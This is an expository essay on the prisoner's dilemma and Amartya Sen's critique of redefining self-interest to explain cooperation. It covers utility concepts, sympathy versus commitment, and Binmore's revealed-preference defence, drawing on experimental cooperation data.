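# Redefining self-interest to explain cooperation: Sen's critique and its bearing on artificial agents

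## The prisoner's dilemma, payoffs and utility

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. Economists and philosophers use it as the simplest model of a conflict between private and common interest, such as when two countries fish the same waters. A player who cares only about his own earnings will defect. Many people cooperate, however, and game theorists often respond by redefining these people's goals to include the other player's gains, fairness or duty. The cooperator then appears to be maximising his own utility. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, objected that when self-interest is defined this broadly, the claim that people act from self-interest is true by definition.

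It is well established that people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,609 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person played the game once, for money, against a stranger. Across eight versions of the game with different payoffs, the share who cooperated ranged from 47 to 64 percent.

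They played only once, which matters because even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate when the same two people meet repeatedly, since his partner can repay or punish him later. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts John Nash's comment on their draft that the players' failure to keep defecting over a hundred rounds did not show that defection would be irrational in a single round. Players in a single anonymous round don't have this selfish reason to cooperate, but about half of them still do.

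### The game in numbers

The name comes from a story about two prisoners in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each a lighter sentence for confessing, but confessing harms a partner who stays silent. Staying silent is cooperation, and confessing is defection. Any four payoffs in the right order create the same problem. The usual ones are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) lists as the canonical version. The first number in each cell of the payoff table is the first player's payoff.

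| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives the first player more in both cases, so game theorists call it a dominant choice. The first player doesn't have to guess what the second will do or know the second's payoffs. The second player faces the same payoffs and reaches the same conclusion, so both defect and each gets 1.

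Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only his own. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. In each of the other three outcomes, at least one player can gain by switching to defection. If both cooperate, either player can go from 3 to 5, and if only one cooperates, he can go from 0 to 1.

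Experimenters often add a second condition, that two cooperators together earn more than an exploiter and their victim together. Here the totals are 6 and 5, so the condition holds, and mutual cooperation produces the largest combined payoff in the game.

One of the eight games that Gächter and colleagues ran comes close to these proportions, with payoffs of 800, 500, 200 and 20. Of the people who played only that game, 53 percent cooperated. In a companion experiment, where each participant made a choice in all eight games, 38 percent of students at the University of Nottingham and 40 percent of Mechanical Turk workers cooperated under the same payoffs. The rate depends on who plays and how the experiment is run, but it was well above zero in all three groups.

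People also respond to the size of the payoffs, which pure self-interest does not easily explain. A player who wants only money for himself defects in all eight games, however large the gaps between payoffs. But among the people who played once, cooperation averaged about 59 percent in the four games where mutual cooperation paid far more than mutual defection (500 against 200) and about 52 percent in the four where it paid only a little more (500 against 400).

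Researchers disagree about which gap matters most. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 earlier studies and found that the loss a lone cooperator risks best explained the variation in cooperation across one-shot games. When Gächter and colleagues reran her analysis on only the games that met both conditions above, the effect of risk was no longer statistically significant. Only 36 games remained, so their reanalysis weakens her result but doesn't refute it. Their own experiments are better evidence because they varied one gap at a time. The gain from mutual cooperation was the only factor that mattered throughout those experiments.

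### Material payoff and utility

So far, the numbers in the table have been material payoffs, meaning what a player receives, such as dollars or years of freedom. Utility is a separate number that ranks outcomes for a player, and it reflects how much he cares about his material payoff and whether he cares about anything else. Gächter and colleagues distinguish the two and make no claim about how their money payoffs relate to utility. Textbooks often begin by treating them as the same. In the introductory chapters of CORE Econ's *Social preferences* and the units before it, each player's utility is his own payoff until the text introduces people who care about others.

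Utility has had several meanings. For Jeremy Bentham and the economists who followed him, it meant welfare, the pleasure or satisfaction a person gets. Later economists mostly took it to mean preference, with the higher number going to the outcome a person ranks higher, whatever his reasons. Others have based it on choice, so that a higher number means only that the person would pick that outcome if he could. These meanings are easily mixed. CORE Econ, for example, defines utility as the value a person places on an outcome, then adds that people choose outcomes with higher utility over those with lower. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argued that choices cannot define the payoffs of a game and that the numbers have to represent preferences.

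The meaning of "she cooperated because it maximised her utility" depends on how utility is defined. If utility is welfare, the sentence means that cooperating left her better off than defecting would have, which may well be false. If utility is preference, it means that she ranked the result of cooperating above the alternative, and she may have done so out of duty even though it left her worse off. If utility is choice, it means only that she cooperated.

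Game theory took its version of utility from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who worked it out in the 1940s. They started with a person's preferences among gambles and made four assumptions: he can compare any two gambles; his ranking never runs in a circle; no outcome is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else; and mixing the same third prospect into two gambles never reverses his preference between them. They proved that, under these assumptions, one can give each outcome a number such that he always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

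We can find the utility of a payoff of 3 by setting the utility of 5 at 1 and the utility of 0 at 0, then offering a person either 3 for certain or a gamble that pays 5 with probability p and otherwise nothing. If he is indifferent when p is 0.7, the utility of 3 is 0.7. In money, 3 is 0.6 of 5, and the utility is higher because he is cautious about risk. Utilities do not measure pleasure. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so nobody can use them alone to compare how much two people gain from an outcome.

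None of these conditions requires the person to be selfish. The outcomes he ranks can include what the other player gets, so he may prefer "3 for me and 3 for her" to "5 for me and nothing for her" without breaking any of them. Unselfish players can still face the dilemma. Suppose two players each give all their winnings to charity, one to a hospital and the other to an animal shelter, and each cares only about their own cause. Neither wants money for himself, but their utilities are still ordered 5, 3, 1, 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that people who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may each achieve less than if they had not pursued them rationally.

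### Three other games

When utility differs from material payoff, two people can face the monetary payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and still be playing a different game. Each player's best choice depends on whether defecting is better than cooperating in each of two cases. With the original numbers, defecting is better in both, giving 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Replacing these numbers with different utilities changes the player's best choice only if it reverses at least one of those comparisons. The table below gives one player's utilities, and the other player's are symmetric.

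| | Both cooperate | He cooperates alone | He defects alone | Both defect | His best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Defect, whatever the other does |
| Cooperation dominant | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Cooperate, whatever the other does |
| Assurance (stag hunt) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Do what the other does |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | Do the opposite of the other |

In the second row, the player adds 3 to the value of any outcome in which he has cooperated. This reverses both comparisons, since 6 is more than 5 and 3 is more than 1, so cooperation becomes the dominant choice and the dilemma disappears. The example in CORE Econ works the same way. Two farmers can each use either a pesticide that damages the other's crop or a harmless method. Whatever his neighbour does, a farmer who switches to the harmless method loses 1 and the neighbour gains 2. If he cares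 enough about the neighbour to accept that trade, he will choose the harmless method whatever the neighbour does.

The third row lowers the value of exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 2, as might be the case for someone who would feel ashamed of it, and leaves the other values unchanged. The player now prefers to cooperate with a cooperator (3 against 2) and to defect against a defector (1 against 0). This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria in which the players make the same choice, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer the first. They may still defect if they doubt each other, because with these numbers a player expects to do better by cooperating only if he thinks the other is more likely than not to cooperate too.

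In the last row, his payoff from cooperating alone rises from 0 to 2. He still prefers to defect against a cooperator, but he would now rather cooperate alone than have both players defect. This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. *Social Dilemmas* gives a gentler example, a busy parent whom the school has asked to bring refreshments to a party. She would like other parents to do it. Failing that, she would share the work, and she would rather do all of it than have no party. In chicken, the stable outcomes are those where one player cooperates and the other takes advantage. Changing the payoffs in this way can explain why one person cooperates, but not why two people both cooperate, each correctly expecting the other to.

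Cooperation also depends on whose utilities change. If the first player has the assurance utilities but the second keeps the original 5, 3, 1 and 0, the second still defects because defection dominates for him. If the first player knows this, he defects too, and each gets 1, as before. His shame at exploiting a cooperator doesn't lead him to cooperate when he has good reason to expect the other player to defect.

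*Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which gave people in 125 countries the same choice. A participant could take 100 dollars or 70 dollars, and if both he and an unknown partner took 70, the researchers would give 400 dollars to a climate charity. Worldwide, 69 percent took the smaller sum. If we count only the money the players receive, this is not a prisoner's dilemma, because two cooperators get 70 dollars each and two defectors get 100 each. But which game a participant is playing also depends on how much he values the donation. Suppose it is worth v dollars of his own money to him. If v is below 30, he should take the 100 dollars whatever his partner does. If v is above 30, he is in an assurance game, in which he prefers to take 70 if his partner does and 100 otherwise.

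The results fit that reading fairly well. The University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026), an account of the larger study that grew out of the same experiment, reports that participants who expected others to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves. On average, participants expected only 47 percent of their compatriots to cooperate. A risk-neutral person with that expectation will cooperate if the donation is worth about 64 dollars or more to him (30 divided by 0.47). However, the researchers paid only one in ten participants in a single country drawn at random, and in eleven countries the question was hypothetical from the start. Some people may have cooperated because it was pleasant to say so and unlikely to cost them anything.

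The 64-dollar figure also illustrates a problem with every rewriting of this kind. The researchers inferred it from what participants chose, assuming that they maximised a utility of a certain form, and didn't ask them what the donation was worth to them. If more participants had taken the 100 dollars, the same method would have produced a lower value for the donation and fitted just as well. The researchers did have some evidence besides the choices themselves. Participants who were more altruistic, more patient or more willing to take risks cooperated more often, a result that could have come out the other way.

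The same holds for somebody who cooperates once, with a stranger, in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. A theorist can replace the 5 with a 2 and show that the cooperator maximised his utility, or can reply that he was never in a prisoner's dilemma. The 2 is informative about him if the theorist has other grounds for it, such as his refusal of similar gains elsewhere. But if the only ground is that he cooperated, it is hard to see how the 2 explains his cooperation rather than just renaming it.

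## Sen's objection to self-interest by definition

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, made the same complaint about economic theory as a whole. He gave two reasons why economic models usually assume that people are egoists. Economists built their models to answer an old question about what would happen if everyone were selfish, and they had found a way to define a person's interests so that he furthers them whatever he does. Neither reason was based on observing real people.

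### Edgeworth's first principle

The essay, which Sen first gave as a lecture at Oxford in 1976, opens with Francis Edgeworth, one of the founders of mathematical economics. In 1881, Edgeworth stated as the first principle of economics that every agent acts only from self-interest. He thought most of his contemporaries were actually "impure" egoists who also cared to some extent about the general good, but he considered the principle close enough to the truth in war and trade, the two activities he wanted to analyse.

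The principle also suited Edgeworth's question. For more than a century, philosophers and economists had argued about whether people who pursued only their own interests would serve everyone's. Edgeworth gave a precise answer for markets. Under certain general assumptions, self-seeking traders who compete with one another reach an outcome that no group of them could improve on by trading only among themselves. This result holds whether or not real traders are selfish, because it concerns only traders who are. Ninety years later, Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn took up the same question in a textbook, asking whether a selfish economy could produce an orderly result as well as whether it does. Sen did not object to the question, but work of this kind cannot be evidence that people are selfish, because it assumes they are.

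Sen also thought Edgeworth had compared egoism with too few alternatives. Edgeworth defended egoism by arguing that people in war and trade don't behave like utilitarians, who give everyone's happiness equal weight. But people also act for their families, friends, neighbours, colleagues or social class. Someone who cooperates with his own trade union and defects against everyone else is neither an egoist nor a utilitarian.

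### How a definition makes every choice self-interested

The other argument for egoism assumes nothing about what people care about. Suppose a player in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game knows that his partner has cooperated. He can take 3 and leave her with 3, or take 5 and leave her with nothing, and he takes the 3. A theorist says he has "revealed" a preference for the first outcome, gives it a higher number than the second, and calls these numbers his utility. By this definition, the player has maximised his own utility. If he had taken the 5, the theorist would have swapped the two numbers and reached the same conclusion.

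The procedure works for anybody whose choices are consistent. Sen wrote that whether you are an egoist, a "raving altruist" or a class-conscious militant, "you will appear to be maximizing your ...". He called the approach definitional egoism. You can escape it only by choosing inconsistently, for example by taking the 3 on one occasion and the 5 on the next in the same situation. The theorist must then conclude that your choices are inconsistent or that your preferences have changed.

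Each step is harmless if "utility" is only a number that records what someone chooses. The conclusion sounds like a claim about selfishness because in ordinary speech a person's "own utility" suggests his own benefit. "Preferred" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean "chosen" or "better for the person choosing". Sen objected to using both meanings at once, because together they imply that whatever a person chooses is better for him, without anyone having to check whether it is. He had no strong view about which meaning was correct.

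Sen compared the two routes to egoism to tax avoidance and tax evasion. Arrow and Hahn avoid the question of whether people are selfish by studying a hypothetical economy, which is like lawfully avoiding tax. Definitional egoism is more like tax evasion, because those who rely on it treat the question as answered.

Sen complained that this leaves economists with "a remarkably mute theory", in which preferences explain behaviour and behaviour defines the preferences. He agreed with Paul Samuelson, the economist who developed the revealed-preference approach, that the theory is not meaningless, because inconsistent choices would refute it. But inconsistency is difficult to test for. Someone who eats fish on Monday and beef on Tuesday may simply like variety, and someone who chooses differently a year later may have changed his tastes. Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who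 thought the theory impossible to refute, some who thought it had survived every test, and some who thought it plainly false.

Even perfectly consistent choices would not show that people are selfish, since a player who cooperates in every game is as consistent as one who always defects. This is easy to miss when studying shoppers, because economists relate a shopper's preferences to the goods in his own basket. They do so because he controls the basket when he shops, but he may also care about many other things.

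Sen thought the approach rested on the idea that we can learn what someone thinks of the alternatives only by watching him choose. He recalled an English literature examination at Calcutta University in which candidates had to compare Hermia and Helena, the two young women in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, and then answer the question "Whom would you choose?" A candidate who answered only that question would have told the examiner very little about either character. Sen thought the approach ignores other sources of information, such as what people tell us. He also thought it infers too much from choices, since a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, and the person's own welfare is only one of them.

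### What ordinary self-interest predicts

A theory based on self-interest in its ordinary sense makes predictions, and some of them are absurd. In Sen's example, a stranger asks him the way to the railway station. Sen points to the post office instead and asks the stranger to post a letter for him on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope and check for anything valuable. Each man does what suits him, since neither gains anything by being honest or helpful.

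Sen told this story while discussing public goods, such as roads and parks, which many people can use at once. Governments need to know how much people value such projects, and economists had designed payment schemes to get truthful answers, assuming that people will lie whenever they gain by it. Sen doubted this assumption, and so did the economist Leif Johansen, who argued that no society could survive without norms of honesty where incentives are missing. Their objection requires only that people pass up advantageous lies often enough to make "people always maximise their gain" a poor general assumption, not that people always tell the truth.

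A joke about directions is weak evidence, though readers can compare it with their own experience of asking the way. The experiments on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma are better evidence, since about half the players gave up money they could have had for certain. A definitional egoist would answer that the man who gives honest directions prefers to be honest and the player who cooperates prefers to cooperate, so both maximise their utility. But he would have said the same about a liar and a defector, so his defence leaves the theory unable to predict what people will do.

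### One ranking for four purposes

Economists usually describe a person with a single ranking of outcomes. Sen pointed out that they expect this ranking to show the person's interests, his welfare, his view of what should be done, and what he chooses. These often differ, as they might for the player whose partner has cooperated.

He would earn more by defecting, which pays 5 instead of 3. Suppose that her disappointment would bother him a little, making the 5 worth only 4 to him. His welfare would still be higher if he defected, but he cooperates because he thinks it would be wrong to exploit her. A ranking that puts cooperation first matches his moral judgement and his choice, but not his earnings or his welfare. Now suppose that he plays again when he is short of money and defects, while still thinking it wrong. A ranking based on his choices would now put defection first, and an economist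 who also took it to show his moral views would wrongly conclude that he approved of defecting.

Sen wrote that a person who had no use for such distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", the fool of the essay's title. He thought that economic theory describes people's mental structure too simply, although other critics often complain that the description is too elaborate.

The economist John Harsanyi had already proposed using two rankings, one of a person's "subjective" preferences and one of the "ethical" preferences he would have if he were equally likely to end up in any position in society. Sen considered this an improvement, but it has no clear place for someone who makes a sacrifice for his neighbourhood or class, since he is neither being impartial nor doing what is best for himself. Sen proposed ranking the rankings themselves, for example by how moral they are.

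### Sympathy and commitment

If people can choose something other than what is best for their own welfare, there must be more than one way to care about others. Sen used the example of torture to distinguish two of them. It is sympathy if knowing that someone is torturing others makes you sick, and commitment if the knowledge doesn't make you feel personally worse off but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

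Sympathy, in Sen's sense, means that one person's welfare depends psychologically on another's. Commitment means choosing an act that you believe will leave you with lower welfare than another act open to you. Someone who gives up 2 points because he misread the payoff table has not shown commitment, because he did not believe that another choice would leave him better off.

Both can lead to the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose again that a player knows his partner has cooperated, and suppose that her 3 points please him as much as 3 of his own. Cooperating is then worth 6 to him and defecting 5, so he cooperates out of sympathy and is better off for it. Another player gets no pleasure from his partner's points. He knows he would be better off with 5 than 3, but he cooperates because he thinks it would be wrong to exploit her. An observer who sees only their choices cannot tell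 the two players apart.

Sen illustrated the difference with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed and says this was unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one, of course. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, because he got the apple he would have chosen.

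The second boy wins the argument, but Sen thought the first boy's anger showed that he would probably have taken the small apple out of commitment, even though this would have left him worse off. Had he been motivated by sympathy, he would have enjoyed seeing his friend with the large apple, so he would have lost nothing when his friend took it.

The philosopher Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the story shows commitment, and in a chapter on the example Peacock sets out an account in which the boy follows a norm. On this reading, the boy may think that whoever chooses should leave the larger share for the other, and be angry because his friend broke the rule. This would fit with commitment if following the rule would have cost him something. But his anger alone doesn't settle the question, because he might instead have been looking forward to feeling generous and be annoyed that his friend deprived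 him of the chance.

Sen's clearest case comes from Bernard Shaw's play *The Devil's Disciple*, in which Richard Dudgeon is ready to hang in another man's place. The man's wife assumes Dudgeon did it out of sympathy for her husband or love for her. He denies both and says he had no motive and no interest. He explains that he could not take his own neck out of the noose and put another man's in.

A person can also act out of duty when duty coincides with his own welfare. To cover such cases, Sen offered a wider definition of commitment, under which a person is committed if he would have done the same thing had it not been best for him. Suppose someone keeps a promise and would have felt remorse if he had broken it. He may be better off for keeping it, but he is still committed if he would have kept it without the threat of remorse. Sen admitted that this is hard to establish, even about oneself,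 because we don't always know what we would have done in other circumstances.

He also admitted that commitment plays little part in most shopping, apart from unusual cases such as a boycott of South African avocados. He thought it mattered more in voting and at work. One vote has almost no chance of deciding a large election, so a voter who faces any trouble or expense can usually expect to lose by voting, yet turnout is often high. Employers cannot watch everything their workers do, so every economic system relies partly on people doing more than pay and fear of punishment would get them to do.

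None of this makes committed people irrational. Sen saw little merit in arguing over how to define rationality, because the issue was whether people pursue their own interest in every act. Someone who insists that defecting is the only rational choice must assume three things: that we should judge acts only by their consequences, that we should judge each act separately instead of following rules, and that only the consequences for ourselves count. A cooperator might reject the first because he gave his word, the second because he thinks a rule of cooperating is worth keeping even when he would do better by breaking it, or the third because his partner's 3 points matter too. Sen borrowed another argument from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. An egoist who asks why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's must also explain why he should give up a pleasure today for one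 next year.

### Whether sympathy is selfish

Sen described behaviour based on sympathy as egoistic "in an important sense", since "one is oneself pleased at others' pleasure and pained by others' pain". Helping someone can therefore serve one's own welfare. Sen's claim covers only help that is based on sympathy, though some readers have taken it to mean that all sympathetic help is a kind of self-interest. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, pointed out that Sen says in parentheses that we can have sympathy for people and help them without the help being based on sympathy. It is based on sympathy only if we would not have helped without the comfort we expected from it.

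Peacock reduced this to three conditions: the act benefits another person, it benefits the person who does it, and he does it for his own benefit. Sympathy may therefore involve no action. A man delighted to hear that a friend has recovered from an illness feels sympathy in Sen's sense, but he did nothing to cause the recovery, so it makes no sense to ask whether his motive was selfish.

Many sympathetic acts fail the third condition. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Peacock quotes, argued that when we care about another person's welfare as we do our own, we feel good if they do well, but we don't help them to get that feeling. We can test this with the torture example. A person who only wanted to stop feeling sick could turn off the news. Someone who would rather see the prisoners freed than forget about them is concerned for the prisoners, even though their suffering pains him.

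The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* traces the contrary view to an argument that treats every desire as a kind of hunger. A hungry person wants food for the satisfaction of having eaten, and on this view a person who gives a present wants the satisfaction of seeing someone pleased. The entry replies with the case of a parent who saves money so that his young children will prosper long after he is dead. He will never know whether they did, so he cannot be saving for the pleasure of finding out. An egoist could say that the parent enjoys hoping now that they will prosper. But the parent knows that his plans may fail, so he may get little comfort from them, and he may be giving up money he needs.

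People also act from several motives at once. In another of the entry's examples, a driver slows down near children both to avoid hurting them and to avoid a conviction for reckless driving. Her second motive is self-interested, but her concern for the children is still genuine. The entry calls an act altruistic in a weak sense if the good of others is at least part of the motive, and in a strong sense if the person also expects to lose by it. Strong altruism is close to Sen's commitment, but commitment is broader. For example, someone who returns a borrowed book on time because he promised to may be acting out of commitment, though not for the lender's good.

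Sen later accommodated this criticism. In 1997, he distinguished "altruism through sympathy", in which the helper pursues his own welfare through someone else's, from altruism in which the other person's well-being remains a separate concern. Peacock found a related problem in the 1977 definitions. Suppose a volunteer spends an evening at a homeless shelter for the pleasure of it, knowing that he would have enjoyed the cinema more. His act is based on sympathy, because he does it for his own pleasure, but it also meets Sen's first definition of commitment, because another choice would have left him better off. Peacock concluded that whether an act is committed depends on the person's reason for it, not on how he expects it to affect his welfare. This seems right, but it means that nobody can identify commitment just by adding up what a person gained and lost.

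### Whose desire it is and what it is for

Sen noted that Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, had already argued against definitional egoism in sermons published in 1726. Butler accepted that all my desires are mine and that satisfying them pleases me. But if that were enough to make them self-love, he argued, nobody could act from anything else, and the term would no longer distinguish one motive from another. Self-love normally means a desire for our own happiness in general. Desires for particular things, such as food, revenge or a friend's recovery, are different, and people sometimes ruin themselves by acting on them.

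Butler also argued that the pleasure of getting something depends on having wanted it. A friend's recovery pleases me because I wanted him to recover, so the pleasure cannot be what made me want it. His argument shows that concern for others need not begin as a search for pleasure, but it doesn't rule out that some people have found helping others pleasant and now do it for that reason.

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, developed the point about ownership in 1958. According to Schmid's *Philosophical Egoism* (2010), Feinberg showed that no convincing account of desire leads from "people act on their own desires" to "people act for their own benefit". For example, a player who acts on his own desire for his partner to get her 3 points is acting for her benefit.

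The philosopher Martin Hollis gave the two claims different names. Psychological egoism is the claim that everyone ultimately aims at his own benefit, which is a claim about human motives and could be false. Philosophical egoism is the claim that everyone is moved only by his own desires, whatever they are for. A man who dies to save strangers could still be a philosophical egoist if he wanted to save them. Definitional egoism is persuasive because it relies on something close to philosophical egoism, which is hard to deny, and then presents the result as psychological egoism.

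Schmid went further than most philosophers who accept Feinberg's argument and questioned whether we always act on our own desires. He used an incident that the economist Herbert Gintis described in a talk. Gintis was standing with his suitcases outside a conference building, unable to find the button that opened the door. A passer-by pressed it for him and left without waiting for thanks. Schmid thought that if someone had asked her why, she would probably have said "because he couldn't find it", and would not have mentioned any desire of her own.

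One could object that she gave the reason that justified her action and left out the desire that moved her. Schmid therefore added to the example a colleague who was closer to the button, could see the problem, and did nothing. Both had the same justification for helping, so a question about why she pressed the button and her colleague didn't must be about motivation. Schmid thought it would still be natural for her to answer that Gintis wanted to get in and her colleague didn't bother to help.

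Philosophers have a strong reason to resist this conclusion. On the usual account of action, a movement counts as my action because some desire or other favourable attitude of mine explains it, so acting directly on another person's desire looks impossible. Schmid answers that the intention has to be mine, but the desire behind it can be someone else's. The passer-by intended to press the button, but she was moved by Gintis's wish to get in, which she was aware of through empathy. Schmid thinks philosophical egoism is a cultural ideal of the self-reliant person, and that many ordinary acts of help don't conform to it.

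Sen's evidence for this is thin, because he relies on what he expects people would say and knew of no research on what they do say. A passer-by may also leave out her own desire because it is too obvious to mention. The objection to definitional egoism doesn't depend on Sen's argument, though, because Feinberg's narrower one is enough. Even if every action comes from the agent's own desire, it does not follow that every action is selfish. Sen also believed that people can act against their own preferences altogether, but that is a separate dispute.

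### Three questions for any redefinition

Sen's essay suggests three questions to ask whenever a theorist explains cooperation by adding something to a player's utility, though the three-part list is this report's own.

1. What conduct would the theory rule out?
2. Does it keep choice, welfare and motive apart?
3. Is the added term measured independently of the conduct it explains?

A theorist might lower a player's utility for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 2 because the player would be ashamed to do it. If the 2 is fixed in advance, the theory rules out the player's defecting when he knows that his partner has cooperated. But if the theorist can pick a new number after each game, the theory is compatible with anything the player does. A theory that rules things out can still be false. Narrow self-interest, for example, wrongly rules out all cooperation in the one-shot game.

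The 2 may also stand for his welfare, his preference or only his choice. If he cooperated out of duty and would have been happier with the 5, the 2 may describe his choice correctly, but it is wrong as a measure of his welfare. It would also be a mistake to call his motive shame.

To find out whether shame explains a player's cooperation, a theorist needs evidence besides the choice itself. Sen thought this should include introspection and discussion, which economists had tended to distrust. The theorist could ask the player beforehand how he would feel about exploiting someone. People misdescribe their own motives, sometimes without knowing it, so their answers are not decisive. But a player who says he would feel no shame and then cooperates gives the theorist a reason to doubt the explanation. The theorist could never get such a reason from a figure for shame worked out from the player's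 cooperation.

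## Utility as a record of choice

Some economists deliberately infer a person's utilities from his choices, because they regard utility as only a record of what he chooses. This is the broadest redefinition of self-interest, because greed, love, duty and habit all affect choices and therefore the record. Sen criticizes it in much of *Rational Fools*, but defenders of the approach have an answer.

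### From shopping to games

Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938. Economists had by then realised that they could derive what people buy from a ranking of goods alone, without measuring pleasure. Samuelson wanted to go further and develop a theory of the consumer "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Rationality*, 2007). He started with what people buy at different prices and asked whether their purchases were consistent. The economist Ian Little thought this more scientific, because if someone behaves consistently, we can explain his behaviour without referring to anything else (Martins, *Neuroeconomics, Rationality and Preference Formation*, 2007).

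The game theorist Ken Binmore later applied the idea to games. To assign the first player's utilities in the prisoner's dilemma, we ask what he would do if he knew that the second player had cooperated. If he would defect, we give exploiting her a higher number than mutual cooperation, such as 5 and 3. Then we ask what he would do if he knew that she had defected. If he would defect again, we give mutual defection a higher number than cooperating alone, such as 1 and 0.

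On this account, we assign utilities to options according to what the player would choose. In passages that Lehtinen quotes, Binmore therefore calls it "nonsense" to say that a player defects because defecting has the higher utility. He calls this mistake the causal utility fallacy.

He concluded that a player who would defect after learning the other's move, whichever it was, will also defect without knowing it. He also concluded that someone who understands all the payoffs and still cooperates was not in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever sums of money the experimenter offered. On this view, about half of the people who played once for Gächter and colleagues would have been playing some other game. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the analysis of the dilemma trivial and thinks it never deserved its enormous literature.

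### Whether this answers Sen

The best defence of Binmore's approach is that he makes no claim about motives. He uses "preferred" only to mean "chosen", which avoids the double meaning that Sen objected to. He therefore does not infer that a cooperator gains by cooperating, as a definitional egoist would.

Sen also complained that the theory does not explain behaviour, and Binmore largely agrees on this point. He wrote that when a utility function fits someone's behaviour, we learn that the behaviour is consistent but not why. People who cooperate in a single round may care about each other's welfare, or they may be unknowingly following a social norm that suits people who meet repeatedly. Binmore pointed out that both explanations fit the choices equally well.

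Binmore prefers to explain the choices by an unconscious norm rather than by concern for others, because people play the game differently as they gain experience, and a utility function that fits a beginner's choices will predict later ones badly. Lehtinen objects that an unconscious norm is as much a psychological hypothesis as concern for others, so revealed preference gives no reason to favour it. The evidence about experience may be a good reason, but if Binmore relies on it, he is arguing about what motivates people, which is what Sen wanted economists to study.

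So Binmore escapes Sen's charge of egoism, but only by giving up the claim that utility explains why people cooperate.

Lehtinen argues against defining payoffs by choices, because a player chooses only an action and the outcome also depends on what someone else does. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth and she decides whether to accept. Darcy would rather she accepted than refused, but he cannot reveal this preference by choosing between the two, because Elizabeth makes that choice.

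Binmore avoids the difficulty by asking what a player would do if he already knew the other player's move, which an experimenter could find out by letting him move second. Lehtinen replies that this is a different game. If we may consult choices from other situations, we could also ask the player to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and he would choose mutual cooperation. In the simultaneous game, we observe only one act. If a player cooperates, cooperation may be his dominant strategy, or he may be in an assurance game and expect the other player to cooperate, or he may be in a game of chicken and expect the other player to defect.

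Lehtinen accepts that a rational player defects in a true prisoner's dilemma, but he denies that this is true by definition. Defection follows only if the player also avoids dominated choices, which a confused player might not do. If a player cooperates, the claim that he was not in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore a hypothesis about him, and his cooperation alone cannot confirm it.

### Why one choice proves nothing

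For any single choice, a theorist can always find a utility function that the person maximised:

1. List the options, such as cooperating and defecting.
2. Observe which one he chooses.
3. Give that option a utility of 1 and every other option a utility of 0.
4. Conclude that he chose the option with the highest utility.

The steps work whatever the options are and however the person chose between them, even by tossing a coin. A theorist who may start again with each choice can apply them to a lifetime of choices.

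An even quicker method is to give every option a utility of 0, which the theorist can do without observing the person's choices. Whatever the person chooses, no other option has a higher utility, so he has maximised his utility.

Binmore saw this danger in backward induction, a method of solving a game by working out the last move first and reasoning back to the beginning. Lehtinen quotes his remark that any behaviour in such a game is compatible with the method if theorists may "fill in the payoffs after the event". Payoffs filled in afterwards can also fit any choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

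### How several choices can conflict

The theorist can make a claim that could be false only by keeping each outcome's utility the same from one choice to the next. Suppose a player can choose between outcomes directly. He chooses 3 points each over 5 for himself and none for his partner, and he chooses 5 and none over 1 point each. But when offered 1 point each or 3 points each, he chooses 1 each. No fixed utilities can fit all three choices, because the first two require 3 each to have a higher utility than 1 each, and the third requires the reverse.

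Economists have turned this idea into axioms. A person directly reveals a preference for A over B if he chooses A when he could have had B. He violates the weak axiom of revealed preference if he also chooses B when he could have had A. The strong axiom extends this to chains, so that someone who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C must not choose C when A is available.

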